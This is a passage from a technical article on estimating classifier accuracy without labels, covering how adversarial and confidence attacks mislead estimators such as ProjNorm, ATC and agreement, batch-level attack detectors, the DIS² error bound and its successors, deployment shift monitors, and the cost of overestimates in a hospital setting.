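Yu and colleagues tested five estimators against PGD in the 2022 paper that introduced ProjNorm, the score based on retraining a network on its own predictions. They attacked every image in the CIFAR-10 test set at 14 attack sizes from 0.25 to 8. To put the methods on a common scale, they fitted a line from each method's score to the true error on artificially corrupted images, then used that line to predict the error on the attacked images.

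The paper gives no unit for these sizes, but they are almost certainly brightness levels out of 255. On a scale from 0 to 1, a change of 8 would be eight times the whole range. A size of 8 is therefore about 3% of the range, a common choice in this literature. (Changes of less than half a level vanish when a file stores whole-number brightness values, so the smallest attacks require direct access to the network's input.)

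The next table gives true and predicted error rates in percent.

| Size | True error | Mean confidence | ATC | Agreement | ProjNorm |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 5.6 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| 0.25 | 31.4 | 19.3 | 14.6 | 16.0 | 7.2 |
| 0.5 | 67.0 | 17.4 | 12.0 | 23.0 | 22.5 |
| 0.75 | 87.4 | 7.0 | 5.8 | 24.6 | 28.7 |
| 1 | 96.0 | −0.3 | 1.3 | 18.4 | 31.8 |
| 2 | 99.9 | −6.2 | −2.2 | −0.3 | 26.4 |
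| 8 | 100.0 | −6.5 | −2.4 | – | 28.1 |

The negative error rates come from the fitted line. On the corrupted images, higher mean confidence went with lower error, and the line predicts an error of only 3.5% for clean images. Strongly attacked images have even higher mean confidence than clean ones, so the line predicts an error below zero for them. The prediction stays at −6.5% from size 3.5 upward, presumably because mean confidence is almost 100% and can barely rise further. ATC levels off at −2.4% for a similar reason, once almost every image is above its threshold. Without the line, both methods would estimate an accuracy of about 100%.

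Mean confidence follows the pattern of the linear example. Its predicted error rises to 19.3% under the weakest attack, while many images are near the boundary, and then falls as they move past it. Between attack sizes 0.75 and 1, it passes back through 3.5%, its value on clean images, although the classifier is then wrong on about nine images in ten. An operator who treated both unusually low and unusually high confidence as warnings would still miss an attack of that size. ATC also passes back through its clean value in this interval.

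*On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty* (2024) reports that attacked images could have lower uncertainty than the originals at an attack size of 8 levels. A detector that flagged low uncertainty could therefore find them, but choosing to flag low rather than high uncertainty required knowing in advance that the attack had made the network very confident.

ProjNorm did best overall, but its estimates were still far off. Its root mean squared error across all perturbation sizes, including zero, was 66 points, compared with 89 to 95 for the other methods. It overestimated accuracy by 72 points at size 8 and was the least accurate method at size 0.25.

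Yu and colleagues optimised the attack only to cause mistakes, not to evade detection or mislead an estimator, so the results are not a worst case. Even so, most of the estimators failed almost completely.

### When only some of the inputs are adversarial

An attacker will rarely control every input. Suppose that 20% of the images are attacked at size 8 and the rest are clean. The true error is

$$0.8 \times 5.6 + 0.2 \times 100 = 24.5\%.$$

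Mean confidence is an average over images and the fitted line is straight, so the predictions combine in the same proportions:

$$0.8 \times 3.5 + 0.2 \times (-6.5) = 1.5\%.$$

The predicted error is lower than the 3.5% for clean data, although the true error has more than quadrupled. Each additional 10% of images attacked raises the true error by 9.4 points and lowers the predicted error by 1 point. Someone monitoring mean confidence would therefore conclude that the classifier had improved.

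The attacked images can also hide an unrelated problem. If the clean images became harder, so that their predicted error rose from 3.5% to 6%, the prediction for the whole mixture would be $0.8 \times 6 - 1.3 = 3.5\%$, the same as normal.

ATC's predictions also combine in this way, because ATC counts images separately. It would predict an error of 3.1%, compared with 4.5% on clean data. The same calculation doesn't work for ProjNorm, because ProjNorm retrains a network on the whole batch. Yu and colleagues did not test mixtures.

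### Why a second network may not help

Agreement seems better protected, because an attack computed on one network may not work on another. If the first network is wrong on every attacked image, the accuracy estimate from disagreement (GDE) equals the share of images on which the second network gives the same wrong label, so GDE fails only if the wrong labels transfer.

In the stress test, the error predicted from agreement peaked at 24.6% at attack size 0.75, when the true error was 87.4%, and fell to −0.3% at size 2. That is below the 5.2% predicted for clean images, so the two networks evidently disagreed less often on these attacked images than on clean ones. At size 2.5 the prediction was −3.4%, and the mean squared error Yu and colleagues report across all sizes implies an average of about −5% for the larger attacks.

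*Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, by Waseda, Nishikawa and colleagues (2021), took images that fooled one network and recorded whether a second network gave them the right label, the same wrong label or a different wrong one. Most of the images that fooled the second network got the same wrong label from both. This happened more often when the networks had similar architectures and when the attack was larger. But the networks sometimes made different mistakes even when they had the same architecture and the same starting weights.

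Adversarial inputs can make two networks choose the same wrong label far more often than chance, even when there are many classes. With 1,000 classes, two networks that are both wrong would choose the same label about 0.1% of the time by chance. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016) found rates of 12% to 40% for attacks not aimed at a particular class.

Attacks that aim at a particular class transfer much less well. Waseda and colleagues chose a random wrong class as the target for each of 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. They computed the attack on ResNet-18 and tested the attacked images on VGG-16, which has a different architecture. In a second version, they computed the attack on ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121 together.

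| Attack computed on | ResNet-18 right | Only VGG-16 right | Different wrong labels | Same wrong label |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ResNet-18 | 414 | 3,910 | 250 | 426 |
| ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121 | 1,988 | 1,954 | 216 | 842 |

They did not compute GDE, but its overestimate for ResNet-18 can't exceed the share of identical wrong labels, which is 8.5% for the first attack and 16.8% for the second. On the first attack, GDE would have shown that something was badly wrong.

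If spread evenly over the pixel values, the changes in this experiment would be about 4.6 levels each. That is well above the sizes at which agreement failed in the stress test, so attack size doesn't explain why agreement did so much worse there. More likely reasons are that the stress test did not aim at particular classes and that its two networks probably started from the same pre-trained weights. Here again, training two similar networks gives little independent evidence. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023) notes that transfer weakens across architectures and that leading another model to a specific class is much harder than causing a mistake.

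One explanation for shared wrong labels is that attacks exploit real but fragile patterns in the data, called non-robust features. Networks learn these patterns because they help predict the label, although people can't recognise them. If an attack adds "dog" features to a picture of a cat, any network that learned those features may label it "dog". Two networks can still disagree if the attack also adds some "frog" features and one network relies more on those.

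Waseda and colleagues tested whether attacks add only meaningless noise to images. They gave attacked images the wrong labels that the attack had aimed for and trained new networks on them. If the noise were meaningless, the new networks should have done no better on ordinary images than the 10% expected by chance. In one experiment, a new ResNet-18 classified 51.3% of them correctly, but a different set of target labels gave 10.2%.

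This may also explain ProjNorm's weak response. ProjNorm fine-tunes a network on attacked images with the original network's wrong predictions as labels, which is almost the same experiment. If those labels match non-robust features in the images, the new network can recover much of what the original network learned. Its parameters may therefore move less than an error of 100% would suggest.

Some attacks do not use shared features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes these "adversarial bugs" from attacks based on non-robust features. These bugs presumably transfer less often, so agreement should reveal them better. Agreement should also work against attacks that search for the smallest change that causes a mistake, because Waseda and colleagues found that these hardly transferred.

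But an attacker who knows both networks doesn't have to rely on transfer. Waseda and colleagues could make two networks misclassify the same image as two different wrong classes in over 90% of attempts on CIFAR-10. Making both networks predict the same wrong class should be no harder, and would bring GDE's accuracy estimate close to 100%.

### Attacks on confidence alone

An attacker can also distort an estimate without changing the network's accuracy. *Calibration Attacks* (2024) studies attacks that raise, lower or scramble a network's confidence but leave its predicted labels unchanged.

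Suppose a natural shift has lowered a classifier's accuracy to 70% and its mean confidence to 75%. An attack then raises the confidence of every prediction to 95% without changing the predicted labels. Accuracy stays at 70%, but AC rises from 75% to 95%, and ATC rises to 100% if its threshold is below 95% confidence, so these estimates no longer show the original drop. GDE uses only the two networks' predicted labels, so it changes only if the altered images happen to change the second network's predictions.

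Attacks in the other direction cause false alarms. Cheng and colleagues altered the Samoyed photograph so that the network still labelled it correctly, but with only 2.3% confidence. Their attack minimises the sum of two losses. The first is low when the network gives the true class a high probability. The second, with weight $\lambda$, is low when the network spreads its probability evenly over all $K$ classes. At the minimum, the true class has probability

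$$\frac{1+\lambda/K}{1+\lambda}.$$

At the attack's minimum, with $\lambda = 5$ and ten classes, the correct class has a probability of 25% and each other class has 8.3%. If the attack reached this minimum on every image, the classifier would always be right and AC would be 25%. In practice, a larger $\lambda$ also caused some wrong predictions.

*Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks* (2024) warns that an attacker could also do harm by causing a false alarm, changing the calibration figures an operator monitors so that the operator has to take a working system out of service. It also points out that defences against attacks that cause wrong labels don't necessarily protect calibration.

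### What a whole batch can reveal

The main reply to these results is that an estimator uses many inputs at once. A single adversarial image is notoriously hard to detect, but Yu and colleagues suggest that an attack on a whole batch may be easier to detect, because it may leave a pattern across the images even if each one looks normal.

*USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) provides good evidence for this. Its test compares the network's internal features on a batch with those on a reference set of clean images. It measures how widely the features are spread and how they respond when random noise is added to each image. The test sets its alarm threshold by repeatedly shuffling the two sets together and checking how large a difference arises by chance, which keeps false alarms to about 5% of clean batches.

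On CIFAR-10 attacks of 4 levels, the full test detected every batch of ten attacked images, while an earlier method detected 29% of them. Batches that mixed attacked and unattacked images were harder to detect. When 10 of the 50 images in a batch were attacked, the full test detected 35% of batches and the measure of spread alone detected 78%. When 20 of the 50 were attacked, the full test detected 90%.

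Even the 35% detection rate is useful over many batches, because clean batches set off the full test only 3.8% of the time. In 100 batches, an operator would expect about 35 alarms if a fifth of the images were attacked and about four if none were. An operator who relied on mean confidence would see no sign of a problem, however many batches they examined.

Attackers who know the test can make it less sensitive. Against attacks designed to evade it, the full test still detected 82% of batches of ten attacked images and all batches of 30 or more. The measure of spread, which was best at detecting diluted attacks, detected only 19% of batches of ten and 61% of batches of 50 when used alone. Attacks that combine dilution and evasion would probably be harder to detect than attacks that use only one.

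The test also reacts to harmless changes, since it detects any difference in the distribution that affects its measures. A new scanner at a hospital, for example, might trigger an alarm without any attack. An alarm is a reason to distrust the accuracy estimate, but it doesn't measure how many predictions are wrong, so someone would still need labels to replace the estimate.

Another approach is to change each input slightly and check whether the prediction stays the same. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* by Kalita and Singh (2026) used six mild changes, including a small rotation, blur and added noise. Its score combined the share of changes that left the predicted label the same with how little the confidence moved. With attacks of 2 levels, this score separated clean from attacked images with an AUROC of 0.83. Confidence had an AUROC of 0.37,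 which is worse than guessing, because attacked images usually had higher confidence than clean ones.

Their theory helps explain the difference. Let $\gamma$ be the gap between the two highest raw scores that a network gives an image, and let $\Delta$ be the change in all the raw scores after a mild alteration. If the predicted label changes, then

$$\gamma \le |\Delta_{\hat y}| + \max_{j \ne \hat y} |\Delta_j| \le \sqrt{2}\,\lVert \Delta \rVert .$$

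The label changes only if the fall in the top score and the rise in another class's score together cover the gap between them. With a gap of 5, this requires $\lVert\Delta\rVert$ to be at least 3.5. Strongly attacked images can have large gaps, so if their labels change easily, their scores must be unusually sensitive. These images may be far from the decision boundary in score but close to it in pixels, which would reconcile their high confidence with Zhou and colleagues' statement that adversarial images tend to be near decision boundaries.

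On clean data, consistency was worse than confidence at identifying mistakes in every family of models that Kalita and Singh tested, so it can't generally replace confidence. An attacker could also evade the consistency check by penalising instability, although this made the attack succeed much less often.

*Unsupervised Accuracy Estimation of Deep Visual Models using Domain-Adaptive Adversarial Perturbation*, by Lee, Woo and colleagues (2023), uses small perturbations to estimate accuracy. The method adapts a copy of the classifier to the unlabelled target images, then looks for small changes to each image that change the copy's prediction. It estimates the error from how often the original classifier disagrees with the resulting labels. The method is meant for natural shifts, so its use of adversarial changes doesn't show that it would withstand an attacker.

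### Newer estimators and robust training

No later study seems to have repeated the 2022 stress test on newer estimators, but we can infer the likely results from their formulas. For example, a confident prediction adds almost nothing to the gradient score of Xie and colleagues, so strongly attacked images should lower the predicted error, much as they do with mean confidence.

Transport estimates would again miss mistakes that leave the share of predictions in each class unchanged. If an attack on ten equally common classes makes the network label cats as dogs, dogs as frogs and so on in a cycle, always with 99% confidence, the transport estimate is 99% but the true accuracy is zero. If the attack instead made the network label every image "frog", the estimate would fall to about 10%, which is the true accuracy.

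Mean confidence should be less misleading for robustly trained networks, at least under attacks no larger than those in training. The usual way to train them is adversarial training, which includes attacked images with their correct labels in the training data. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, a network trained this way against smaller attacks began misclassifying images at widely varying steps of the 20-step attack, and one trained against larger attacks still classified many images correctly after all 20 steps. When a mistake appears late, the attack has fewer steps left to raise the network's confidence in it.

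Cheng and colleagues found that AC overestimated the accuracy of an ordinary CIFAR-10 network by 85 points under an attack of about 5 levels, while random noise rarely caused much overconfidence. They also tested robustly trained networks but report those results only in plots.

They also describe an earlier method, confidence-calibrated adversarial training, that addresses the estimate's problem more directly by training the network to give attacked images low confidence. Suppose a network trained this way had 94.4% accuracy and 95% mean confidence on clean CIFAR-10 images, and gave every attacked image the minimum confidence of 10%. If a fifth of the images were attacked and the network misclassified them all, AC would be $0.8 \times 95 + 0.2 \times 10 = 78\%$, only 2.5 points above the true accuracy of 75.5%. Most of the overestimate would return if an attacker found changes that still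 produced confident mistakes.

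## Can an estimate be made to err on the safe side?

Developers can make a label-free estimate low enough to stay at or below the true accuracy on almost all the natural shifts tested so far, but it is then typically about 15 points too low. The best-developed method is DIS², a bound from the 2023 paper in which Rosenfeld and Garg also showed that the standard estimates are too high on most shifts. DIS² searches for a simple way to label the data that still fits the source but gives the classifier the highest possible error on the target. It then uses that error as an upper limit on the classifier's real error.

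### Deriving the bound

Let $\hat h$ be the classifier, and let $\epsilon_S(h,h')$ and $\epsilon_T(h,h')$ be the rates at which two classifiers disagree on the source and on the target. Their disagreement discrepancy is the difference:

$$\Delta(h,h') = \epsilon_T(h,h') - \epsilon_S(h,h').$$

The true labels can be treated as one more classifier, $y^*$, which is always right. Disagreeing with $y^*$ is the same as being wrong, so

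$$\epsilon_T(\hat h,y^*) = \epsilon_S(\hat h,y^*) + \Delta(\hat h,y^*).$$

Target error is source error plus the rise in error from source to target. The developers can measure source error, but measuring the rise requires target labels, which they don't have.

They therefore train another classifier $h'$, called the critic, to agree with $\hat h$ on the source and disagree with it on the target. The critic's discrepancy can be measured without labels because it only compares two sets of predictions. Unlabelled data can't identify accuracy without an assumption, as Garg and colleagues proved, and DIS² assumes that the critic's discrepancy is at least as large as that of the true labels:

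$$\Delta(\hat h,y^*) \le \Delta(\hat h,h').$$

Substituting this into the identity gives the bound, apart from sampling error. With $n_S$ source and $n_T$ target examples that were not used to train the critic, the theorem states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\epsilon_T(\hat h,y^*) \le \hat\epsilon_S(\hat h,y^*) + \hat\Delta(\hat h,h') + \sqrt{\frac{(n_S+4n_T)\ln(1/\delta)}{2\,n_S n_T}},$$

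where the hats on $\epsilon_S$ and $\Delta$ mark measured values. The last term comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of bounded quantities can stray from its expected value. Each target example adds either 0 or $1/n_T$ to the measured sum. Each source example adds $1/n_S$ if the critic repeats a mistake of the classifier, subtracts $1/n_S$ if the critic rejects a right answer, and otherwise adds nothing. A source example can therefore move the sum over twice the range, which accounts for the factor of 4.

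The tumour classifier has 6.8% error at the training hospitals and 29.7% at the new one. Suppose a critic disagrees with it on 3% of source patches and 28% of target patches, measured on 5,000 of each. The discrepancy is 25 points, and with $\delta = 1\%$ the sampling term is 4.8 points. The upper bound on the error is $6.8 + 25 + 4.8 = 36.6\%$, so the hospital can expect an accuracy of at least 63.4%, and the true accuracy is 70.3%. But if training had found only a weak critic with a discrepancy of 15 points, the lower bound on accuracy would have been 73.4%, which is above the true accuracy.

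One reason to believe the assumption is that developers train the critic to disagree with the classifier, whereas the true labels were not chosen for that purpose. But the search for a critic is limited. Rosenfeld and Garg use linear critics, which receive either the network's internal features or its logits (the raw class scores). If the true labelling is also a linear function of the features or logits used, the best possible critic always satisfies the assumption. Otherwise, it may or may not.

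### How often the bound held

| Critic | Training of classifier | Coverage | Mean overestimate, where too high | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Logits | other | 98.9% | 0.1 | 14.9 |
| Features | other | 100% | none | 28.1 |
| Logits, no sampling term | other | 75.6% | 7.7 | 8.9 |
| Logits | domain-adversarial | 75.0% | 4.8 | 9.5 |
| Features | domain-adversarial | 100% | none | 19.2 |

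Outside domain-adversarial training, the bound on logits failed on about one shift in 90, and then by a tenth of a point. The standard estimates did far worse, all with coverage below 30%. But the bound is loose. A classifier with a true accuracy of 80% would typically get a guarantee of about 65%, or about 52% if the critic uses features.

Much of the caution comes from the sampling term. Some BREEDS tests had only 68 target images, which makes the term at least 18 points. Without the term, the estimate was too high on about a quarter of the shifts. The averages don't show whether those failures came from small samples, which larger samples would fix, or from critics that fell short of the true labels' discrepancy. If the critics fell short, larger samples would reveal it, because the term that now covers the shortfall would shrink.

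Target labels, once available, can confirm that the assumption held for a particular shift. It must have held if the measured target error is far enough below the source error plus the critic's discrepancy. Rosenfeld and Garg applied this check to shifts with at least 500 target images, allowing a one-in-a-million chance of error. The check confirmed the assumption for 55.7% of shifts with feature critics and 25.7% with logit critics, and left the rest undecided.

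The exception is domain-adversarial training, and they explain why one should expect it. Suppose someone shows you equal numbers of source and target images, and you guess "target" whenever the critic and the classifier disagree. You will be right with probability

$$\tfrac12\big[1-\epsilon_S(\hat h,h')\big] + \tfrac12\,\epsilon_T(\hat h,h') = \frac{1+\Delta(\hat h,h')}{2}.$$

If domain-adversarial training limits the accuracy of guessing whether an example comes from the source or target data to 60%, no critic can have a discrepancy above 20 points, even if the classifier's error has risen by 50 points. The training lowers the discrepancy that the bound relies on, but may not reduce the classifier's errors.

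### Two successors that pull in opposite directions

Later work has tried to improve how developers train the critic. Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, found that the original training loss can produce critics that are too lenient. A critic can't be trained directly on its disagreement rate, which doesn't change smoothly, so Rosenfeld and Garg used a smooth substitute. For a critic with score $s_c$ for class $c$, when the classifier predicts $y$ and there are $K$ classes, the substitute loss on target inputs is

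$$\ln\Big(1 + \exp\big(s_y - \tfrac{1}{K-1}\textstyle\sum_{c\ne y}s_c\big)\Big).$$

To maximise the discrepancy, a critic should disagree on any kind of image that is more common in the target than in the source. Marchant and colleagues proved that a critic that minimises the original loss disagrees only where the ratio of source frequency to target frequency is below $K/(2K-2)$, where $K$ is the number of classes. With ten classes, this threshold is 0.56. If a kind of image makes up 7% of the source and 10% of the target, disagreeing on it would add 3 points to the discrepancy. But the ratio is 0.7, so the critic agrees and the bound omits those 3 points. With two classes the threshold is 1, so the problem disappears and the tumour example is unaffected.

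The replacement loss is $-\ln(1-p_y)$, where $p_y$ is the probability that the critic gives to the classifier's prediction. Training the critic with this loss gave the largest discrepancy in almost 80% of 130 combinations of shift and model. For domain-adversarial networks, it reduced the number of failed bounds from 13 to 6. Both versions of the bound still failed more often than the theorem allows when $\delta$ was small.

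Mishra and Liu (2025), in *ODD*, contend the opposite, that the original critics disagree too much. Where source and target overlap, the objective rewards the critic both for agreeing and for disagreeing. They argue that a classifier trained on the source should do about as well on target inputs that resemble source inputs, so disagreement there is unjustified. *ODD* trains another classifier to tell source from target, and weights each target input's disagreement loss by the probability that the input comes from the target.

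On logits, outside domain-adversarial training, this reduced the mean error from 15.3 to 11.9 points but lowered coverage from 98.9% to 93.4%. Mishra and Liu describe the result as still reliable, which is true compared with ATC, but the bound failed on 6.6% of shifts even though they set $\delta$ to 1%. The bound also needs the extra assumption that the classifier makes no more mistakes in the overlap on the target than on the source. A shift that only makes difficult familiar inputs more common violates that assumption.

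The stricter critic is the better choice for a user who mainly fears overestimating accuracy, but it can be too strict to be useful. In Marchant and colleagues' detailed results on unattacked data, their loss gave an error bound of 100% for 7 of 17 pairs of source and target. In one of these pairs, the target was a set of blurred CIFAR-100 images on which the true error was 35.5%.

Mishra and Liu also extend the theorem to cases where the labelling rule changes, for example when a hospital adopts a new definition of a disease. The bound then needs an extra term $\lambda$, the smallest combined error that any single classifier of the allowed kind can achieve on source and target. Calculating $\lambda$ requires target labels, so they set it to zero, as the original bound implicitly does.

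### Does a broken spurious feature defeat the bound?

The premise that nobody chose the labels against the classifier still holds when a spurious feature stops matching the label, but only if the critic can use the true feature. This comes from a calculation in the two-feature model, not an experiment. The classifier there predicts the sign of $x+b$, and its error rises from 4% to 36% when the spurious feature $b$ stops matching the label. The true label is the sign of $x$, which is linear in the two features, so a critic that receives both can reproduce it.

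The best critic instead relies entirely on the spurious feature, predicting the sign of $b$. It disagrees with the classifier on 6% of source inputs and 54% of target inputs, a difference of 48 points. Without the sampling term, the bound is $4 + 48 = 52\%$ error, or an accuracy of at least 48%, and the true accuracy is 64%.

In the earlier case where the true feature weakens to between 0.2 and 1.2, ATC estimated an accuracy of 46% and the true accuracy was 28%. The critic that predicts the sign of $x$ disagrees with the classifier on 4% of the source and 72% of the target, and the bound gives exactly 28%. But if the critic receives only the classifier's score, $x+b$, it can do little more than move the cut-off between the two classes. The best cut-off gives a discrepancy of 41 points and a lower bound of 55%, which is 27 points above the true accuracy and a larger error than ATC's.

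The bound fails completely for the drain-only classifier. If the classifier's features record only the drain, and drains are as common in the target as in the source, every critic has a discrepancy of zero. Apart from the sampling term, the bound then stays at the source error of 25%, even if the correlation reverses and the true error reaches 75%. Rosenfeld and Garg cite evidence that the features of ordinary networks usually contain more than the final layer uses, which is a reason to prefer feature critics when a shortcut is the main worry, even though their average error is 13 points higher.

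### Selected subsets and attacks

Adversarial selection violates the premise because the selector uses the labels to find inputs that the classifier gets wrong. A test set made up entirely of a classifier's mistakes gives 0% accuracy, which is a case of the truly worst-case labels that Rosenfeld and Garg mention but doubt ever occur.

Whether the bound fails there depends on how recognisable the selected inputs are, though this, too, is an inference. If the mistakes are scattered among ordinary images, a critic can't disagree with the classifier on them without also disagreeing with it on the source, so the critic's discrepancy is close to zero. The bound for a classifier with 10% source error would then be little more than 10%, even though its true error on the selected images is 100%. If the selected images have something in common, such as having been taken at night, a critic could learn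 to disagree on them. The OODSelect experiments give some reason to worry that harmful subsets are hard to recognise, since choosing images far from the source in CLIP's feature space did not find them.

When a subset makes up most of the target set, its error can't be much higher than the error on the whole set. If a classifier is wrong on 20% of a target set and someone keeps 77% of it, as in the X-ray example, the error on the selected part can't exceed $20\%/0.77 \approx 26\%$. An upper bound of 35% on the whole set's error would therefore also hold for the selected part.

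Marchant and colleagues tested this directly for attacks. In part of each target set, they changed each pixel value by at most 4 brightness levels, aiming to make the classifier wrong and the critic agree with it. The next table counts the failures in their detailed results for 17 source-target pairs.

| Share of target images attacked | Failures, original loss | Failures, new loss |
|---:|---:|---:|
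| 0% | 0 | 1 |
| 12.5% | 1 | 1 |
| 25% | 6 | 2 |
| 50% | at least 9 | at least 4 |

They ran each attack only once per pair and warn against relying much on the result for any single pair, but across pairs the new loss clearly makes the bound harder to defeat, partly because its bounds are so pessimistic to begin with. Both versions used logit critics, and the theorem gives no guarantee for feature critics against an attacker who knows about them.

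### Lowering the standard estimates

A simpler safeguard is to subtract a margin from an ordinary estimate. If ATC has been at most 12 points too high on 95% of past shifts, a developer could subtract 12 points from its next estimate. Rosenfeld and Garg tested this by leaving out one dataset at a time. They chose the margin that gave the desired coverage on the other datasets, then applied it to the one left out.

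| Estimate | Desired coverage | Achieved coverage | Mean overestimate, where too high | Mean absolute error |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| AC | 95% | 92.2% | 13.8 | 20.1 |
| AC | 99% | 95.6% | 14.9 | 46.5 |
| ATC | 95% | 94.4% | 8.8 | 15.0 |
| ATC | 99% | 97.8% | 12.7 | 30.9 |
| COT | 95% | 94.4% | 6.5 | 14.0 |
| COT | 99% | 95.6% | 4.8 | 23.2 |

All of these missed their targets on the held-out datasets, though the misses for ATC and COT at 95% are trivial, since 94.4% is as close to 95% as possible with about 90 predictions. A user who can tolerate one failure in twenty could reasonably use adjusted COT, which is about as accurate as DIS² and doesn't need a critic.

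When adjusted ATC still overestimated accuracy at the 95% setting, it did so by almost 9 points on average, compared with 0.1 for DIS². Aiming for 99% required a margin so large that the average error doubled. The method subtracts the same margin for mild and severe shifts, although the overestimates are concentrated in the severe ones. It also assumes that future shifts will resemble past ones. If an attacker has reduced accuracy to zero, subtracting 12 points from an estimate of 100% still leaves it 88 points too high.

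### Combining estimates with different errors

Averaging several estimates helps if their errors are unrelated. If two estimates have errors with the same spread $\sigma$ and correlation $\rho$, the spread of the average's error is

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1+\rho}{2}}.$$

Averaging ATC with average confidence reduces the spread of the residuals by half a percent, because the two methods' residuals had a correlation of 0.98. Averaging one of them with ProjNorm could reduce the spread by about 29%, because ProjNorm's residuals were almost uncorrelated with those of the other methods.

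But averaging estimates doesn't remove a bias they share. In the strongest attack of the ProjNorm stress test, averaging the ATC and ProjNorm predictions would have given an estimated error of 12.9%, when the true error was 100%. Using the higher prediction would have been safer, though still 72 points too low.

Taking the lowest of several accuracy estimates is a sensible precaution on natural shifts too, but it takes many estimates to reach high coverage. ATC overestimated accuracy on 71% of shifts outside domain-adversarial training. If other estimates failed equally often and independently, it would take nine estimates to bring the chance that all were too high below 5%, and nobody has that many independent estimates.

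### Alarms for harmful shift

Another approach only raises an alarm when a shift seems harmful, without estimating accuracy. Ordinary shift detectors react to any change in the data, including harmless ones. Detectron, a method from 2023, instead trains critics to disagree with the classifier on a batch of target inputs while still fitting the source data. It raises an alarm if the critics disagree with the classifier much more than they do on fresh source data. The new loss from Marchant and colleagues also helps here. On heart-disease records with five severity classes and batches of only ten patients, it raised the AUROC for detecting the shift from 0.82 to 0.91.

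Detectron needs the training data and new training for every check, which may be impractical in a hospital. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) avoids both with a monitor called D3M. Its final layer is a probability distribution over possible layers, from which D3M draws many slightly different sets of predictions. It records the highest rate at which any of these sets disagrees with the average prediction, first on batches of source validation data and later on batches from the target. D3M raises an alarm if the target rate is above the 90th percentile of the source rates, which sets the false-alarm rate on unchanged data at about 10%.

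On Camelyon17, D3M detected the change of hospital in 89% of batches of ten patches and 99% of batches of 50, and Detectron detected it in 97% and 96%. Both methods detected the change from CIFAR-10 to a fresh reproduction of it less often, in 74% of batches of 50 for D3M and 83% for Detectron. On heart-disease records, D3M's detection rate on batches of 50 averaged 69%, with a standard deviation of 33 points between runs. Another test used models that predicted from hospital records which patients would die within 14 days. D3M raised few alarms over several years in which a model's performance barely changed, but it raised alarms when a model trained on adults aged 18 to 52 was used on older patients.

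This is useful for the hospital with the tumour slides, which could almost certainly tell from fifty unlabelled patches that something was wrong, but not whether accuracy had fallen to 85% or 70%.

The newest work, *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026), extends the idea to tabular foundation models. These models are pre-trained on millions of synthetic tables and can classify new rows from a labelled table without further training. The paper's monitor, CALD, briefly fine-tunes the last part of the model to stay correct on a small labelled set, the anchor, while contradicting its original predictions on the new batch. These goals conflict when the batch resembles the source data, so the loss on the anchor stays high. The model can meet both goals if the batch differs from the source data, so an unusually low anchor loss triggers the alarm.

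They tested CALD on 14 shifts, counting a shift as harmful if accuracy fell by more than 4.8 points. With the model TabICL, CALD detected at least 99% of batches on six of the seven harmful shifts and 71% on the seventh. One of the six was Waterbirds, so CALD can detect a broken spurious correlation. With the model TabPFN, it detected only 46% of batches on Waterbirds and 19% on Camelyon17.

Averaged over the seven harmless shifts, CALD raised false alarms on 43% of batches with TabICL and 53% with TabPFN. In the same tests, monitoring ordinary top-class confidence raised false alarms on 55% of harmless batches and caught 95% of harmful ones, the same detection rate as CALD with TabICL. CALD's advantage over this much simpler monitor is therefore modest, and with TabPFN it caught a smaller share of harmful batches than the monitor did.

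CALD's theory covers less than its experiments. Its false-alarm guarantee, about 7% with the settings used, applies only to batches from an unchanged source. The guarantee does not cover the main results because the researchers chose the learning rates using known shifted data, though a fixed learning rate gave similar average detection. Their theorem about detecting harm requires a condition that failed on all ten benchmarks where they checked it, although the mechanism behind it was present on nine. They exclude pure label shift, changes in the labelling rule, inputs from unknown classes, adversarial inputs and engineering faults from the method's scope.

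Monitors that run continuously also need a definition of harm over time. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) uses the model's average risk since deployment and limits the probability of a false alarm. This average responds slowly to late failures. If the error rate is 5% for 100 days and then jumps to 20%, the average takes another 20 days to reach 7.5%.

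After an alarm, the operator still needs an accuracy figure. Leest and colleagues propose reproducing the observed changes on labelled source data to estimate current performance and to predict how much performance would improve if a data fault were repaired. Like reweighting, this method depends on correctly identifying the cause of the changes.

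## How far can such an estimate be relied on when errors are costly?

A label-free estimate can be good enough for choosing between classifiers or deciding when to investigate. But when errors have serious consequences, it doesn't justify deploying a classifier without some labels from the target data.

### One overestimate, three decisions

Take the classifier from the first section with an estimated accuracy of 85% and a true accuracy of 67%. Suppose a pathologist charges $20 to read a case and never errs, while each mistake by the classifier costs $100. At accuracy $A$, the classifier costs $100(1-A)$ dollars per case, so it is cheaper than the pathologist only if its accuracy exceeds 80%.

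If the hospital approves the classifier based on the estimate, it expects to pay $15 per case and save $5. It actually pays $33 and loses $13. Over 10,000 cases, it loses $130,000 instead of saving the expected $50,000, and the losses continue until somebody checks the estimate.

Now suppose that the hospital has already decided to use a classifier and only has to choose between two. If the estimate favours classifier 1, and the two overestimates are $o_1$ and $o_2$, then

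$$A_2 - A_1 \le o_1 - o_2 .$$

An overestimate that both classifiers share cancels out when the hospital compares them. If the other classifier is right 72% of the time and its estimate is also 18 points too high, the hospital picks the better one. If the other estimate is only 12 points too high, the hospital compares 85% with 84%, picks the worse classifier and loses 5 points of accuracy, or $5 per case. Ranking goes badly wrong when the worse models have the larger overestimates, as they could on the selected chest X-rays.

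An alarm compares the estimate with its own earlier value, so a constant overestimate cancels here too. The DoC estimate starts at the source accuracy of 92% and falls to 85%, which would trigger an alarm set for a 5-point fall even though the estimate is 18 points too high. If the estimate hadn't moved, mistakes would have accumulated until labels arrived. With 100 cases a day and a 37-day wait, a fall in true accuracy from 92% to 67% adds 925 mistakes.

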